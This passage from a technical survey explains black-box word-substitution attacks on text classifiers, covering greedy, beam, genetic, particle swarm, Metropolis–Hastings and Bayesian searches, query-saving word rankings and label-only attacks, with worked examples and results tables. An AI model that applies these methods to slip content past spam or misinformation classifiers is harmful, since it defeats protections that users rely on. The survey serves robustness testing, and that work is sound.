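This is 75% of G for two edits. It falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as m grows.

The example with A, B and C doesn't meet the condition, because C raises the wrong label's score by 0.10 on its own but by 0.33 after B. With a limit of two edits, the best pair raises that score from 0.10 to 0.55, so G is 0.45 and the guarantee would be a gain of at least 0.34. Greedy search gains only 0.30. Even a gain of 0.34 would have left the wrong label at 0.44, short of the boundary, so a guaranteed gain in score may not be enough to change the classifier's decision.

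#### The networks covered by the proof

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of neural network. One is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words. Each filter responds to certain patterns, and the network keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the text. The output is a weighted sum of these strongest responses. The proof assumes that:

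- the network has no dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and no softmax (the final step that turns totals into probabilities)
- the windows don't overlap
- no filter has a negative weight in the final sum
- the search uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's response.

Returns diminish because the classifier keeps only each filter's strongest response. Suppose a filter's strongest response is 2, and two edits in different windows would produce responses of 5 and 4. The edit that produces 4 raises the strongest response by 2 if it is made alone, but adds nothing if the other edit has already been made.

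The other kind is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries a summary of them forward. The summary must be a single number, and the weights that carry it forward and turn it into an output must be positive. The activation function, applied at each step, must never decrease and must be concave, so that equal increases in its input have less and less effect. The recurrent classifier in Lei and colleagues' experiments had 512 numbers in its summary, so the proof does not cover it.

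#### How interacting edits break it

The result can fail even within one window if edits reinforce each other. Suppose a filter's strongest response elsewhere in the text is 3, and two edits in one window each add 2 to a response of 0. Either edit alone leaves the maximum at 3, but both together raise it to 4. The proof treats each window as a single unit, so it doesn't cover a search that edits the words in a window separately. In an ordinary convolutional network, the windows also overlap, and neighbouring edits often share one. In models such as BERT, the effect of a word can depend on any other word in the text, so the proof doesn't apply.

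Adding a softmax also breaks submodularity, though sometimes harmlessly. In the logistic regression example, the total z was 2.2 and the probability of "positive" was 0.90. If two edits each lower the total by 1.1, the first lowers the probability to 0.75 and the second lowers it to 0.50. The second edit lowers the probability more than the first, so returns are increasing, but greedy search still picks the best edits because each edit's effect on the total doesn't depend on the others. Greedy search can fail when edits interact in a way that changes which ones are best.

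Lei and colleagues also tested a search that chooses replacements for five words jointly before it moves on. Against a convolutional classifier for Yelp reviews, with at most 20% of the words changed, it succeeded on 55.9% of texts, compared with 45.0% for a search that changed one word at a time. On a spam filter the figures were 45.3% and 24.9%. Catching interactions between replacements could explain part of the difference, but so could dropout, which was switched on during the test and made the classifier's scores vary at random. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement. Their search also used gradients to choose the words, so it wasn't a black-box attack.

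### Choosing which words to change first

An importance ranking is approximate in two ways. It measures each word's effect in the original text, but earlier edits may change that effect. It also measures the effect of deleting a word, whereas the search will replace it. A film's title, for example, may have a large effect on the score but no acceptable replacement.

Yoo and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words. One deletes each word in turn, and another replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. Both take one query per word. PWWS, a ranking from a 2019 attack, multiplies the effect of the placeholder by the largest gain from any of the word's real replacements. This lowers the rank of words that have no useful replacement, but it requires testing every replacement before the search can start. For the 12-word sentence, PWWS would use 12 + 60 = 72 queries on the ranking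 alone. A fourth method uses gradients, which aren't available in a black-box search.

As a control, they also changed the words in random order. Against a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, with replacements from HowNet, the placeholder ranking succeeded on 92.3% of texts and random order on 72.3%. With WordNet, the success rates were much closer, at 55.3% and 53.9%, even though the ranking almost doubled the average number of queries, from 118 to 232. The value of a ranking evidently depends on the replacements available, and a tester can easily check whether a ranking helps by running the same search in random order.

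### BeamAttack

Fazla and colleagues extended the 2023 attack and used it on classifiers that detect misinformation. Their search combines a beam with an importance ranking:

1. Rank the words of the original text by importance.
2. In each kept text, mask the next word in the ranking and take the b most probable fillers from RoBERTa, a masked language model related to BERT. The number b is the branching factor. The search can also delete the word or leave it as it is.
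3. Submit the candidates and keep the k that do most to lower the original label's probability and raise the other label's.
4. Repeat until the search has collected a set number of flips, then choose the one whose meaning is closest to the original.

Unlike this description, the published pseudocode tries every important word in each kept text at every step. The measured query counts fit the description better. With k and b both at 100, and every word of a 22-word text counted as important, the pseudocode would need about 220,000 queries for a full second step, but the whole search averaged 16,500 queries for texts of about that length.

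Working through the words in a fixed order limits each step to about k × b candidates, however long the text is, but the beam may have to be wider. Suppose the ranking puts A, B and C from the earlier example in that order, and the search can skip any of them. After the second word, the possible texts are A with B (0.62), A alone (0.70), B alone (0.78) and the original (0.90). A beam of width 2 drops the text with B alone, which is the only one that leads to the flip, so the search needs a width of at least 3.

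The search can reach the flip here only because it can leave a word unchanged, since adding A to B and C takes the score back above 0.50. This option also avoids edits that don't help. Deleting words, however, often damages the grammar, and the attack's rewordings scored far worse with human judges than on the automatic measures.

#### Beam width and branching factor

Fazla and colleagues tested different settings on 30 short passages from a propaganda dataset. The target classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on adversarial examples, which made it harder to fool. The combined score in the table is the BODEGA score, the same mix of success and similarity that Przybyła and colleagues used.

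| Beam width | Branching factor | Queries per text | Success rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 531 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,334 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 40 | 3,657 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 60 | 7,152 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100 | 16,500 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 30 | 3,033 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 60 | 4,836 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 70 | 5,800 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Raising both settings from 10 to 100 multiplied the number of queries by 31. The success rate rose from 0.93 to 1.00, or two more texts out of 30, but it had already reached 1.00 at 20. Beyond that point, the extra queries produced flips that were closer to the originals. Similarity of meaning rose from 0.56 to 0.63, and similarity of characters from 0.78 to 0.84. Someone who only wanted to know whether a flip exists had little reason to go beyond 20 on these texts.

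The first five rows change width and branching together, so they don't show which setting matters more. In the last three, the width stays at 40, and raising the branching factor from 30 to 70 almost doubled the queries and added about 0.035 to the combined score. Only one comparison isolates width. At a branching factor of 60, raising the width from 40 to 60 added about 0.01 to the score and required 48% more queries. With 30 texts, a difference that small could easily be chance.

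Fazla and colleagues chose separate settings for each dataset and classifier. Against the same kind of adversarially trained RoBERTa, their final attack used an average of 499 queries per text on a fact-checking dataset and 15,458 on Twitter threads. They say they lacked the computing power for a full study of the settings.

#### Two ways of ranking

The original BeamAttack measures a word's importance by masking it and recording the change in the correct label's logit, which is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability. Fazla and colleagues compared this with LIME, a general method for explaining a classifier's decisions. LIME submits many altered versions of the text, each with several words changed, and fits a linear model to the results. The model's weight for each word is the word's importance. Because the altered versions combine changes, LIME averages a word's effect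 over many contexts instead of measuring it only in the original text.

LIME used more queries than masking in all seven reported comparisons and had the better combined score in three. Its best result was on fact-checking with BERT, where it scored 0.80 against 0.78 for masking, but it used 5,520 queries per text and masking used 733. On Twitter threads with BERT, masking flipped 90% of the texts with 5,947 queries per text, while LIME flipped 70% with 16,343.

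On one dataset of posts about COVID-19, LIME did better with a beam width of 10 and a branching factor of 20, but masking did better when both were 40. The comparison at 40 seems to rest on only ten texts, so the reversal may be noise. These results give a tester little reason to spend extra computation on LIME by default.

### Finding influential words with fewer queries

Masking words one at a time takes 215 queries for an IMDB film review of average length before the search tries any replacement. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, proposed finding influential words by repeatedly halving the text. BinarySelect submits the text to the classifier twice, removing a different half each time. It then repeats this within the half whose removal lowered the correct label's score more, and stops when one word is left.

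Each halving takes two queries, so finding a word in a text of n words takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries, or 16 for 256 words. BinarySelect stores the score of every part it tests and searches for the next word in the most promising part that it hasn't fully explored. In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, it needed an average of 17 queries to find one word and 57 to find ten. The ordinary ranking needed 231 in both cases, because it has to test every word before it can select the first.

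Halving can miss the most influential word if other words offset its effect. Suppose removing one word from the first half would lower the score by 0.30, and removing another would raise it by 0.25. If the effects add up, removing the whole half lowers the score by only 0.05. A second half whose removal lowers the score by 0.15 looks more promising, although no word in it is as influential. The top word in the ordinary ranking was missing from BinarySelect's first ten words in 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews. For AG News items, which are much shorter, it was missing in 255 of 1,000.

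Ghosh and Rusert then used both methods in an attack with WordNet synonyms and a limit of 15 changed words per text. These are their results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the accuracies they report:

| Dataset | Average length in words | Queries, ordinary ranking | Queries, BinarySelect | Success, ordinary ranking | Success, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 157 | 222 | 150 | 53% | 47% |
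| IMDB | 215 | 317 | 173 | 44% | 28% |
| AG News | 43 | 125 | 127 | 37% | 35% |

On Yelp, BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries, and its success rate fell by about five percentage points. On IMDB, it reduced queries by more but changed the classifier's decision on over a third fewer texts. It did not reduce queries on AG News, where the ordinary ranking already needs few.

The saving also disappears when there is no limit on the number of words the search may change. In that setting, on IMDB with DistilBERT, BinarySelect used 526 queries per text and the ordinary ranking used 407, with almost identical success. To rank every word in a text of n words, BinarySelect has to test all the parts as well as all the words, which takes nearly 2n queries.

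Ideally, a search would use BinarySelect for texts that need few edits and the ordinary ranking for the rest. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that this could reduce the 407 queries to 341, but only if the number of edits each text needed were known in advance. When they used the classifier's confidence in the original text to predict that number, the average was 419 queries or more, slightly worse than with the ordinary ranking.

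#### Hybrid Select and Dynamic Select

Belde and colleagues combined the two approaches within each text. Hybrid Select splits the text into N parts, then splits the most influential part again, and repeats this until the part is no longer than 10% of the original text. It then tests the remaining words one at a time. For a 200-word text and N = 3, the parts shrink to about 67, 22 and 7 words. The three rounds of splitting take nine queries, and testing the last seven or eight words brings the total to about 17. The sentence-level version makes its first split between sentences to avoid cutting through one.

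Dynamic Select chooses N according to the length of the text. It divides a separate set of texts into five groups by length and finds the N that needs the fewest queries in each group. For IMDB, N was 3 for texts of up to 600 words, 2 for those between 600 and 800, and 6 for the longest. For AG News, N was 2 in every group.

The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. Both Hybrid versions use N = 3. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019. Rotten Tomatoes consists of film reviews about 20 words long.

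| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary ranking | BinarySelect | Hybrid, word-level | Hybrid, sentence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 425 (99%) | 484 (98%) | 392 (98%) | 362 (98%) |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | 593 (90%) | 652 (90%) | 475 (98%) | 443 (98%) |
| IMDB, Llama 3 | 430 (98%) | 547 (98%) | 427 (100%) | 454 (97%) |
| Yelp, GPT-2 | 355 (96%) | 461 (97%) | 367 (96%) | 382 (95%) |
| AG News, DistilBERT | 153 (73%) | 153 (73%) | 138 (72%) | 164 (73%) |
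| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 50 (78%) | 54 (78%) | 38 (77%) | 38 (77%) |

Belde and colleagues report a largest average saving of 25.82% over BinarySelect, which they illustrate with a fall from 484 queries to 362. In the same case, the saving over the ordinary ranking, which most attacks use, is 15%. The savings also vary across the other cases. Word-level Hybrid Select saved 20% of the queries for GPT-2 on IMDB and almost none for Llama 3, and it needed slightly more queries than the ordinary ranking for GPT-2 on Yelp.

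On its own, Dynamic Select needed 456 queries for DistilBERT on IMDB, more than the ordinary ranking's 425. Combining it with Hybrid Select reduced this to 395, but the same combination lowered the success rate for GPT-2 on IMDB to 69%, from 90% with the ordinary ranking. A tester would do better to start with word-level Hybrid Select and compare it with the ordinary ranking on a small sample.

A ranking that uses fewer queries can reduce only part of the total, because the search still has to try the replacements. On IMDB, ranking a review of average length takes about half of the 425 queries that the ordinary method uses against DistilBERT, so a ranking that used no queries would still leave more than 200. A less accurate ranking also makes the search change more words. The sentence-level version changed 9% of the text in this case, compared with 7% for the ordinary ranking, and each extra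 word uses up some of the queries that the ranking saved.

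## Randomised search

Greedy search and standard beam search are deterministic, so they submit the same candidates every time they run with the same text, settings and classifier. If they drop an edit that the flip depends on, running them again doesn't help. A randomised search sometimes keeps a candidate that scores worse than the others, so it can leave a path that looked best early on. The drawback is that one run may find a flip that the next misses.

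All the methods below need score access. Unless stated otherwise, a candidate's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so higher is better.

### Sampling which texts to keep

Beam search becomes stochastic, meaning that chance affects its path, if it draws the k texts it keeps at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top k. The softmax function can supply the probabilities:

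P(i) = e^(s_i/τ) / [e^(s_1/τ) + e^(s_2/τ) + … + e^(s_n/τ)]

Here s_i is the score of candidate i, n is the number of candidates and τ is the temperature. The search draws one text, removes it from the pool and draws again until it has k texts. At a very low temperature it almost always keeps the k highest-scoring texts, like ordinary beam search, while at a very high temperature the scores have almost no effect on the draw.

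In the earlier four-edit example, a standard beam of width 2 misses the flip. Edits A, D, B and C score 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 on their own, so sampling at a temperature of 0.1 gives them probabilities of about 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15 on the first draw. The two draws produce A and D in 31% of runs. In the other 69%, the beam contains B or C, and the next round tries B and C together, which flips the label.

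Sampling can also hurt the search, because it sometimes drops A in a text where changing the classifier's decision depends on A. One compromise is to keep the best candidate and sample the rest.

### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm works on a population of texts and combines parts of different members. The attack in Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, goes through these steps:

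1. Make 60 copies of the original and mutate each one by replacing a word.
2. Score the population. If the best text flips the label, stop.
3. Otherwise, copy the best text unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill each of the other 59 places with a child. Select two parents at random, favouring high scores, and take the word at each position from one parent or the other with equal probability (crossover). Then mutate the child.
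5. Return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

Each mutation replaces one word, chosen at random with a preference for words that have many near-synonyms. The search finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and inserts the one that most raises the wrong label's probability. Testing the four candidates takes four queries per mutation, which comes to about 240 per generation and just under 5,000 for a full run, regardless of the text's length.

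Crossover can combine edits that arose separately. If one parent contains B and the other contains C, a child inherits both with probability 1/4. That child is past the decision boundary unless the mutation that follows moves it back across.

#### One selection step

Alzantot and colleagues selected parents in proportion to their scores. According to Morris and colleagues, the version in the TextAttack library uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3.

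Suppose four texts score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0.33, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.33. The exponentials of these are 1.40, 1.95, 2.72 and 3.79, which sum to 9.86. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

| Selection rule | Score 0.10 | Score 0.20 | Score 0.30 | Score 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
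| Softmax, temperature 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

At 0.3, the best text is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as the worst. At 0.1 it is 20 times as likely, so most children descend from it.

The right temperature depends on the range of the scores. Against a very confident classifier, the first generation may score only 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Proportional selection still picks the best text four times as often as the worst, but a softmax at 0.3 gives all four texts probabilities between 0.24 and 0.26. Selection then has almost no effect until some text scores much higher.

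#### The original results

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on IMDB film reviews, changing at most 20% of the words in each review. The genetic search succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A baseline that applied the same mutations to a single text, one after another, succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Using a population helped, but it also took far more queries than the baseline, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of selection and crossover alone.

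On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for entailment, the search succeeded on 70% of 500 pairs. It could edit only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, and the 25% limit allowed two changes in a sentence of that length.

#### When the population becomes near-copies

A genetic search fails when its members become too alike. Crossover between two nearly identical parents produces another near-copy, so only mutation can add anything new. A low temperature or a small population makes this more likely. When it happens, the best score stays flat and the members differ from one another at only one or two positions. A tester can log the average number of differing positions in each generation and raise the temperature or the population size if that average falls sharply.

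A recent successor, GAversary, showed a plateau of this kind. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) first allowed 100 generations and saw no improvement after 20. They don't report how varied the population was, so near-copies are only one possible explanation for the plateau.

GAversary applies up to five mutations to each starting text. To replace a word, it masks the word and looks for substitutes that fit the four words on either side. It lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier for short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, an attack success rate of 77%. BAE, an attack that fills gaps with a masked language model, lowered accuracy to 36.5%, a success rate of 57%. On AG News items, the success rates were 23% for GAversary and 14% for BAE.

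The comparison is weak evidence about genetic search itself, because GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or similarity and changed 21% of the words in the film reviews, against BAE's 14%. Its population size is also uncertain, listed as 60 in the description and 20 in the settings. The reported average of 133 queries per review looks low for either size, since even 20 starting texts with five mutations each need 100 mutations, and each mutation is supposed to compare several replacements by querying the classifier.

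*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) used a much smaller genetic search, with 10 texts and at most 10 generations, to test explanations of a classifier's decisions. The search discarded the lower-scoring half of each generation instead of sampling parents. Even at that size, it took about 250% more time per text than greedy search.

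### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm search keeps the same number of candidate texts throughout and stores the best version each has reached, whereas a genetic search discards texts that aren't selected. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted particle swarm search from a method for continuous numbers that was inspired by flocks of birds.

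The search starts with 60 texts, or "particles", each with one random replacement. Every position in every text also has a number called a velocity, which starts at a random value between −1 and 1. At each iteration, the program records each text's own best version so far and the best version found by the whole population. If no text flips the label, it updates the velocity at position d:

v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

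Here x_d is the current word, p_d is the word in the text's own best version and g_d is the word in the population's best version. I is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the old velocity has less influence as the run goes on.

Each text then goes through up to three changes:

- With probability P_i, it moves towards its own best version. At each position, it takes the word from that version with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v_d)).
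- With probability P_g, it moves towards the population's best version in the same way.
- With probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words already changed, one word receives a random replacement. The probability is 0.5 when a quarter of the words have changed and zero when half have.

P_i falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and P_g rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the search mostly explores around each text's own best version early on and concentrates around the population's best later.

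This schedule matters when the best text early in the search does not lead to a solution. In the example with A, B and C, the population's best text after the first step is the one with A. A text with B keeps that as its own best version, and at first it has only a 20% chance per iteration of moving towards A. That leaves time for a random replacement to add C.

The printed formula for the velocity may contain a sign error. If ω is 0.5 and the old velocity is 0, a word that differs from both best versions gets a velocity of −1 and a 27% chance of copying. A word that matches both gets a 73% chance, although copying it changes nothing. Texts still move towards the best versions, but more slowly where they differ from them. Anyone reimplementing the search should check the formula against the published code.

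#### The original results

Zang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words from each of three datasets, including SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Replacements | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
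| WordNet | Swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | Swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The table omits the published results for genetic search with HowNet because all six figures are identical to those for swarm search with embeddings, which is almost certainly a copying error.

When all three searches used the same replacements, the swarm search beat the other two on every dataset. It also stayed ahead of the genetic search when Zang and colleagues varied the population size and the number of iterations, especially when both were small. But the two searches can use different numbers of queries over the same number of iterations. In the version by Yoo and colleagues, each swarm member tests replacements for every word at each iteration, while each member of the genetic population tests replacements for only one word.

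Swarm search can also end with nearly identical texts, because the pull towards the population's best version grows throughout the run. If the texts converge early, raising P_g more slowly or making more random replacements may keep them varied. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) reuses the discrete swarm but takes its replacements from chains of associations between words.

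### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

Metropolis–Hastings sampling changes one text through a long series of small edits, called a chain. At each step, the program proposes an edit and either accepts it or keeps the current text. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so it can move on from a text that no single edit would improve.

The method requires a target distribution, which assigns a high probability to the kind of text the search wants. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used

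π(x) ∝ LM(x) × C(x)

where LM(x) is the probability of the text according to a language model and C(x) is the target classifier's probability for a wrong label. Fluent texts close to a flip get the highest values. The probability of accepting a move from x to x′ is

α = min{ 1, [π(x′) g(x | x′)] / [π(x) g(x′ | x)] }

where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The two g terms correct for edits that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other.

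Suppose they cancel and all the texts are equally fluent. Once the chain has accepted A, the wrong-label probability is 0.30. Undoing A would return it to 0.10, so the chain accepts that proposal with probability 0.10/0.30, or 1/3. It can then add B (0.22) and C (0.55), and it accepts both moves with certainty because each raises the wrong-label probability.

Zhang and colleagues' black-box version works through the text in order, and each proposal replaces, inserts or deletes one word. For a replacement, the program uses a forward and a backward language model to select 30 words that fit the context, then picks one with probability proportional to π. With up to 200 proposals and 30 candidates each, a run can use about 6,000 queries, which was the limit in the experiment.

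#### The original results

Zhang and colleagues compared this version with the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 SNLI pairs. The target classifiers were an LSTM and BiDAF, a network that compares two texts.

| Dataset | Search | Success rate | Queries | Accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | – |
| IMDB | Metropolis–Hastings | 98.7% | 1,372 | 17.9% |
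| SNLI | Genetic | 76.8% | 972 | – |
| SNLI | Metropolis–Hastings | 86.6% | 682 | 9.7% |

The advantage on SNLI is doubtful because the sampler had no constraint on meaning. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The search changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", and the label went from entailment to neutral. Neutral is the right label for the new sentence, so the classifier didn't make an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes of meaning occur. On IMDB, where they forbade edits to sentiment words and negations, the two searches performed almost equally well. Yoo and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because they couldn't replicate its results.

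#### When the chain gets stuck

A stuck chain rejects nearly every proposal and stays on the same text. One cause is the target distribution, in which a single rare word can divide LM(x) by 1,000, while the wrong-label probability can rise from 0.10 to at most 1, a factor of ten. The fluency term then outweighs any progress towards the boundary. A tester can detect this by recording the share of accepted proposals and the number of different texts visited. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the search is working, since a chain that accepts everything may wander without approaching a flip.

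The adjustable settings are the number of proposals, the number of candidate words, the mix of replacements, insertions and deletions, and the balance between fluency and the wrong label. For example, raising C(x) to a power greater than 1 would give the classifier more weight.

Later attacks adapted the method to finding flips. *R&R* (2021) reports that leaving out part of the acceptance calculation biases the chain towards higher-scoring sentences and makes the attack more effective. The bias would matter if the aim were a representative sample, but a search needs only one good text. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) runs the chain for a fixed number of iterations and then chooses the flip with the smallest modification, whereas Zhang and colleagues' search returns the first flip it finds.

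### Bayesian optimisation

The searches above use scores mainly to decide which texts to build on. Bayesian optimisation uses them to fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested candidates. Evaluating the surrogate doesn't query the classifier, so the program can compare many candidates and submit only the most promising.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to text in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*. Their objective is the negative of the score margin, calculated from the classifier's raw scores.

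#### The surrogate

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each untested text a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. It assumes that similar texts have similar scores, and a function called the kernel defines the similarity of two texts, x and x′:

K(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−Σ 1/β_i)

The sum runs over the positions where the two texts have different words, and σ² sets the overall scale. The program estimates a value β_i for each position from the scores collected so far. A different word at position i multiplies the similarity by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, if β_i is 5, and by e^(−2), or 0.14, if β_i is 0.5. A small β_i therefore marks an important word. The ranking of words changes as results come in, whereas an ordinary importance ranking stays fixed.

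#### Choosing the next query

The program selects candidates by expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(g(x) − g*, 0)]

where g(x) is the uncertain score of x and g* is the best score so far. Suppose the surrogate predicts that one candidate will beat the best score by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It predicts that another will fall short by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected improvements are about 0.11 and 0.15, so the search submits the second. Its likely score is lower, but it has a better chance of a large gain.

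A full search proceeds as follows:

1. Split the text into blocks of 40 words and rank the blocks by the effect of deleting each one.
2. In the top block, submit some random combinations of replacements and fit the surrogate to their scores.
3. Take the best text so far and consider the versions that differ from it by one word in this block. From the 100 with the highest expected improvement, choose four that differ from each other, and submit them.
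4. Refit the surrogate and repeat step 3 until the label flips or the block has used up its query budget, then move to the next block.
5. After a flip, use further queries to look for a flip with fewer changed words.

The time needed to fit the surrogate grows with the cube of the number of scored texts, so twice as many texts take about eight times as long. Blocks keep this time manageable. The program also fits the surrogate to a varied subset of past results instead of all of them.

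#### The original results

Lee and colleagues ran each comparison on 500 texts, with the same source of replacements for both searches. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Rival search | Success, rival | Success, Bayesian | Queries, rival | Queries, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Swarm (HowNet) | 67.2% | 70.8% | 65,860 | 5,176 |
| IMDB | Swarm (HowNet) | 100% | 100% | 113,343 | 352 |
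| AG News | TextFooler (embeddings) | 84.7% | 96.0% | 346 | 154 |
| IMDB | TextFooler (embeddings) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 712 | 339 |
| AG News | PWWS (WordNet) | 57.1% | 77.4% | 367 | 217 |

Bayesian search used roughly 40% to 55% fewer queries than TextFooler and PWWS and flipped many more of the AG News items. One advantage over greedy search is that it can return to a word it has already changed. The savings over swarm search are very large, but they are less informative because swarm search uses many queries, whereas TextFooler and PWWS are greedy searches that use few. None of these comparisons includes beam search.

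Choosing four varied candidates at a time also seems to raise the success rate. Against an LSTM on AG News, the rate was 83.2%, compared with 74.3% for taking the top four. The difference for BERT was only 1.5 percentage points.

The effect of block size is known only from a test on protein sequences, which the method treats like texts. Blocks of two elements gave a success rate of 94.6% with 186 queries, and blocks of 80 gave 100% with 57. But the blocks of 80 changed 25.1% of each sequence, compared with 3.5% for blocks of two. They also needed so many extra queries to undo unnecessary changes that the totals were close, at 403 and 428. Blocks of ten had the lowest total, at 272 queries.

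#### When the surrogate is poor

If the surrogate's predictions are no better than guesses, the search becomes a slow form of random search. This can happen when a block has many words and few scored texts, or when the effect of changing a word depends heavily on which replacement is used. The kernel records only whether two words differ, so "good" is as far from "fine" as it is from "flawless". A tester can check the surrogate by storing its prediction for each candidate before submitting the candidate, then seeing whether higher predictions go with higher scores. If they don't, smaller blocks or more random starting combinations may help.

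### Variation between random seeds

A randomised search gets its random choices from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Running the search again with the same seed repeats the choices, which helps reproduce a result. Measuring how much the result depends on luck requires runs with different seeds. Bayesian search also needs runs with different seeds, because its starting combinations are random.

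Suppose a search attacks 100 texts. It flips 60 of them on every run, never flips 20, and flips each of the other 20 half the time. The average success rate is 70%. If p_i is the chance of flipping text i and N is the number of texts, the standard deviation between runs is

√[Σ p_i(1 − p_i)] / N = √(20 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

Two searches with these same properties would differ by three points or more in about 43% of single-run comparisons, so a result such as 72% against 69% would be weak evidence that one is better. The success rates above from the original experiments on genetic, swarm, Metropolis–Hastings and Bayesian search do not include a measure of spread between seeds. The 1.5-point effect of varied batches on BERT could be noise, but the swarm's 23-point lead over greedy search on IMDB is far too large to be noise.

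A useful report gives the number of seeds and the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the success rate. Five runs with success rates of 68%, 71%, 70%, 73% and 68% have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The report should give the same statistics for the number of queries, because one unlucky run can take many more queries than the rest. A tester comparing two searches should use the same texts for both and fix the number of seeds in advance, since adding runs until one looks good inflates the result.

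The spread between seeds measures only the randomness of the search, not the choice of texts. With 100 texts and a success rate of about 70%, a different random sample of texts would typically shift the result by four or five percentage points, and running more seeds on the same texts can't reduce that uncertainty.

Reporting how often each text flips also helps. In the example, a single run flips 70% of texts on average, while about 79% flip in at least one of five runs. The 79% is a valid measure of how often the search can find a flip, but it takes up to five times as many queries. Comparing it with one run of a deterministic search would be unfair because the random method would have a larger query budget.

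## Searching when only the predicted label is visible

The searches described so far use scores to tell helpful edits from useless ones. With label-only access they lose this signal, because almost every small edit leaves the label unchanged. In the earlier example where only B and C together flip the label, testing A, B and C separately gives the original label each time, so the search can't distinguish any of the three from an edit that does nothing.

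Ranking words by importance fails for the same reason. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so nearly every word would get an importance of zero (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, *LimeAttack*, 2024).

A label-only search can try replacements one at a time, and it will find a label change if replacing a single word is enough. If the change requires a particular combination of replacements, there are soon too many candidates to test. For example, a 12-word sentence with five possible replacements per word has 27,500 candidates with exactly three changed words.

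### Moving back from a flipped text

Most label-only searches therefore start by replacing many words at random until the label changes. The result is usually a poor rewording, so the search then moves the text back towards the original, accepting only changes that keep the label flipped.

In an invented example, a two-label classifier gives the ten-word review "A warm, funny script lifts this small but charming film" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". The search replaces six words and gets "A cosy, comical screenplay elevates this small but delightful movie", which the classifier labels "negative". It then restores one original word per query, from left to right, and keeps each one that leaves the label "negative". The table includes probabilities to explain the labels, but the search doesn't receive them.

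| Query | Word restored | Probability of "positive" | Label | Keep the restoration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm | 0.22 | negative | Yes |
| 2 | funny | 0.47 | negative | Yes |
| 3 | script | 0.55 | positive | No |
| 4 | lifts | 0.57 | positive | No |
| 5 | charming | 0.67 | positive | No |
| 6 | film | 0.52 | positive | No |

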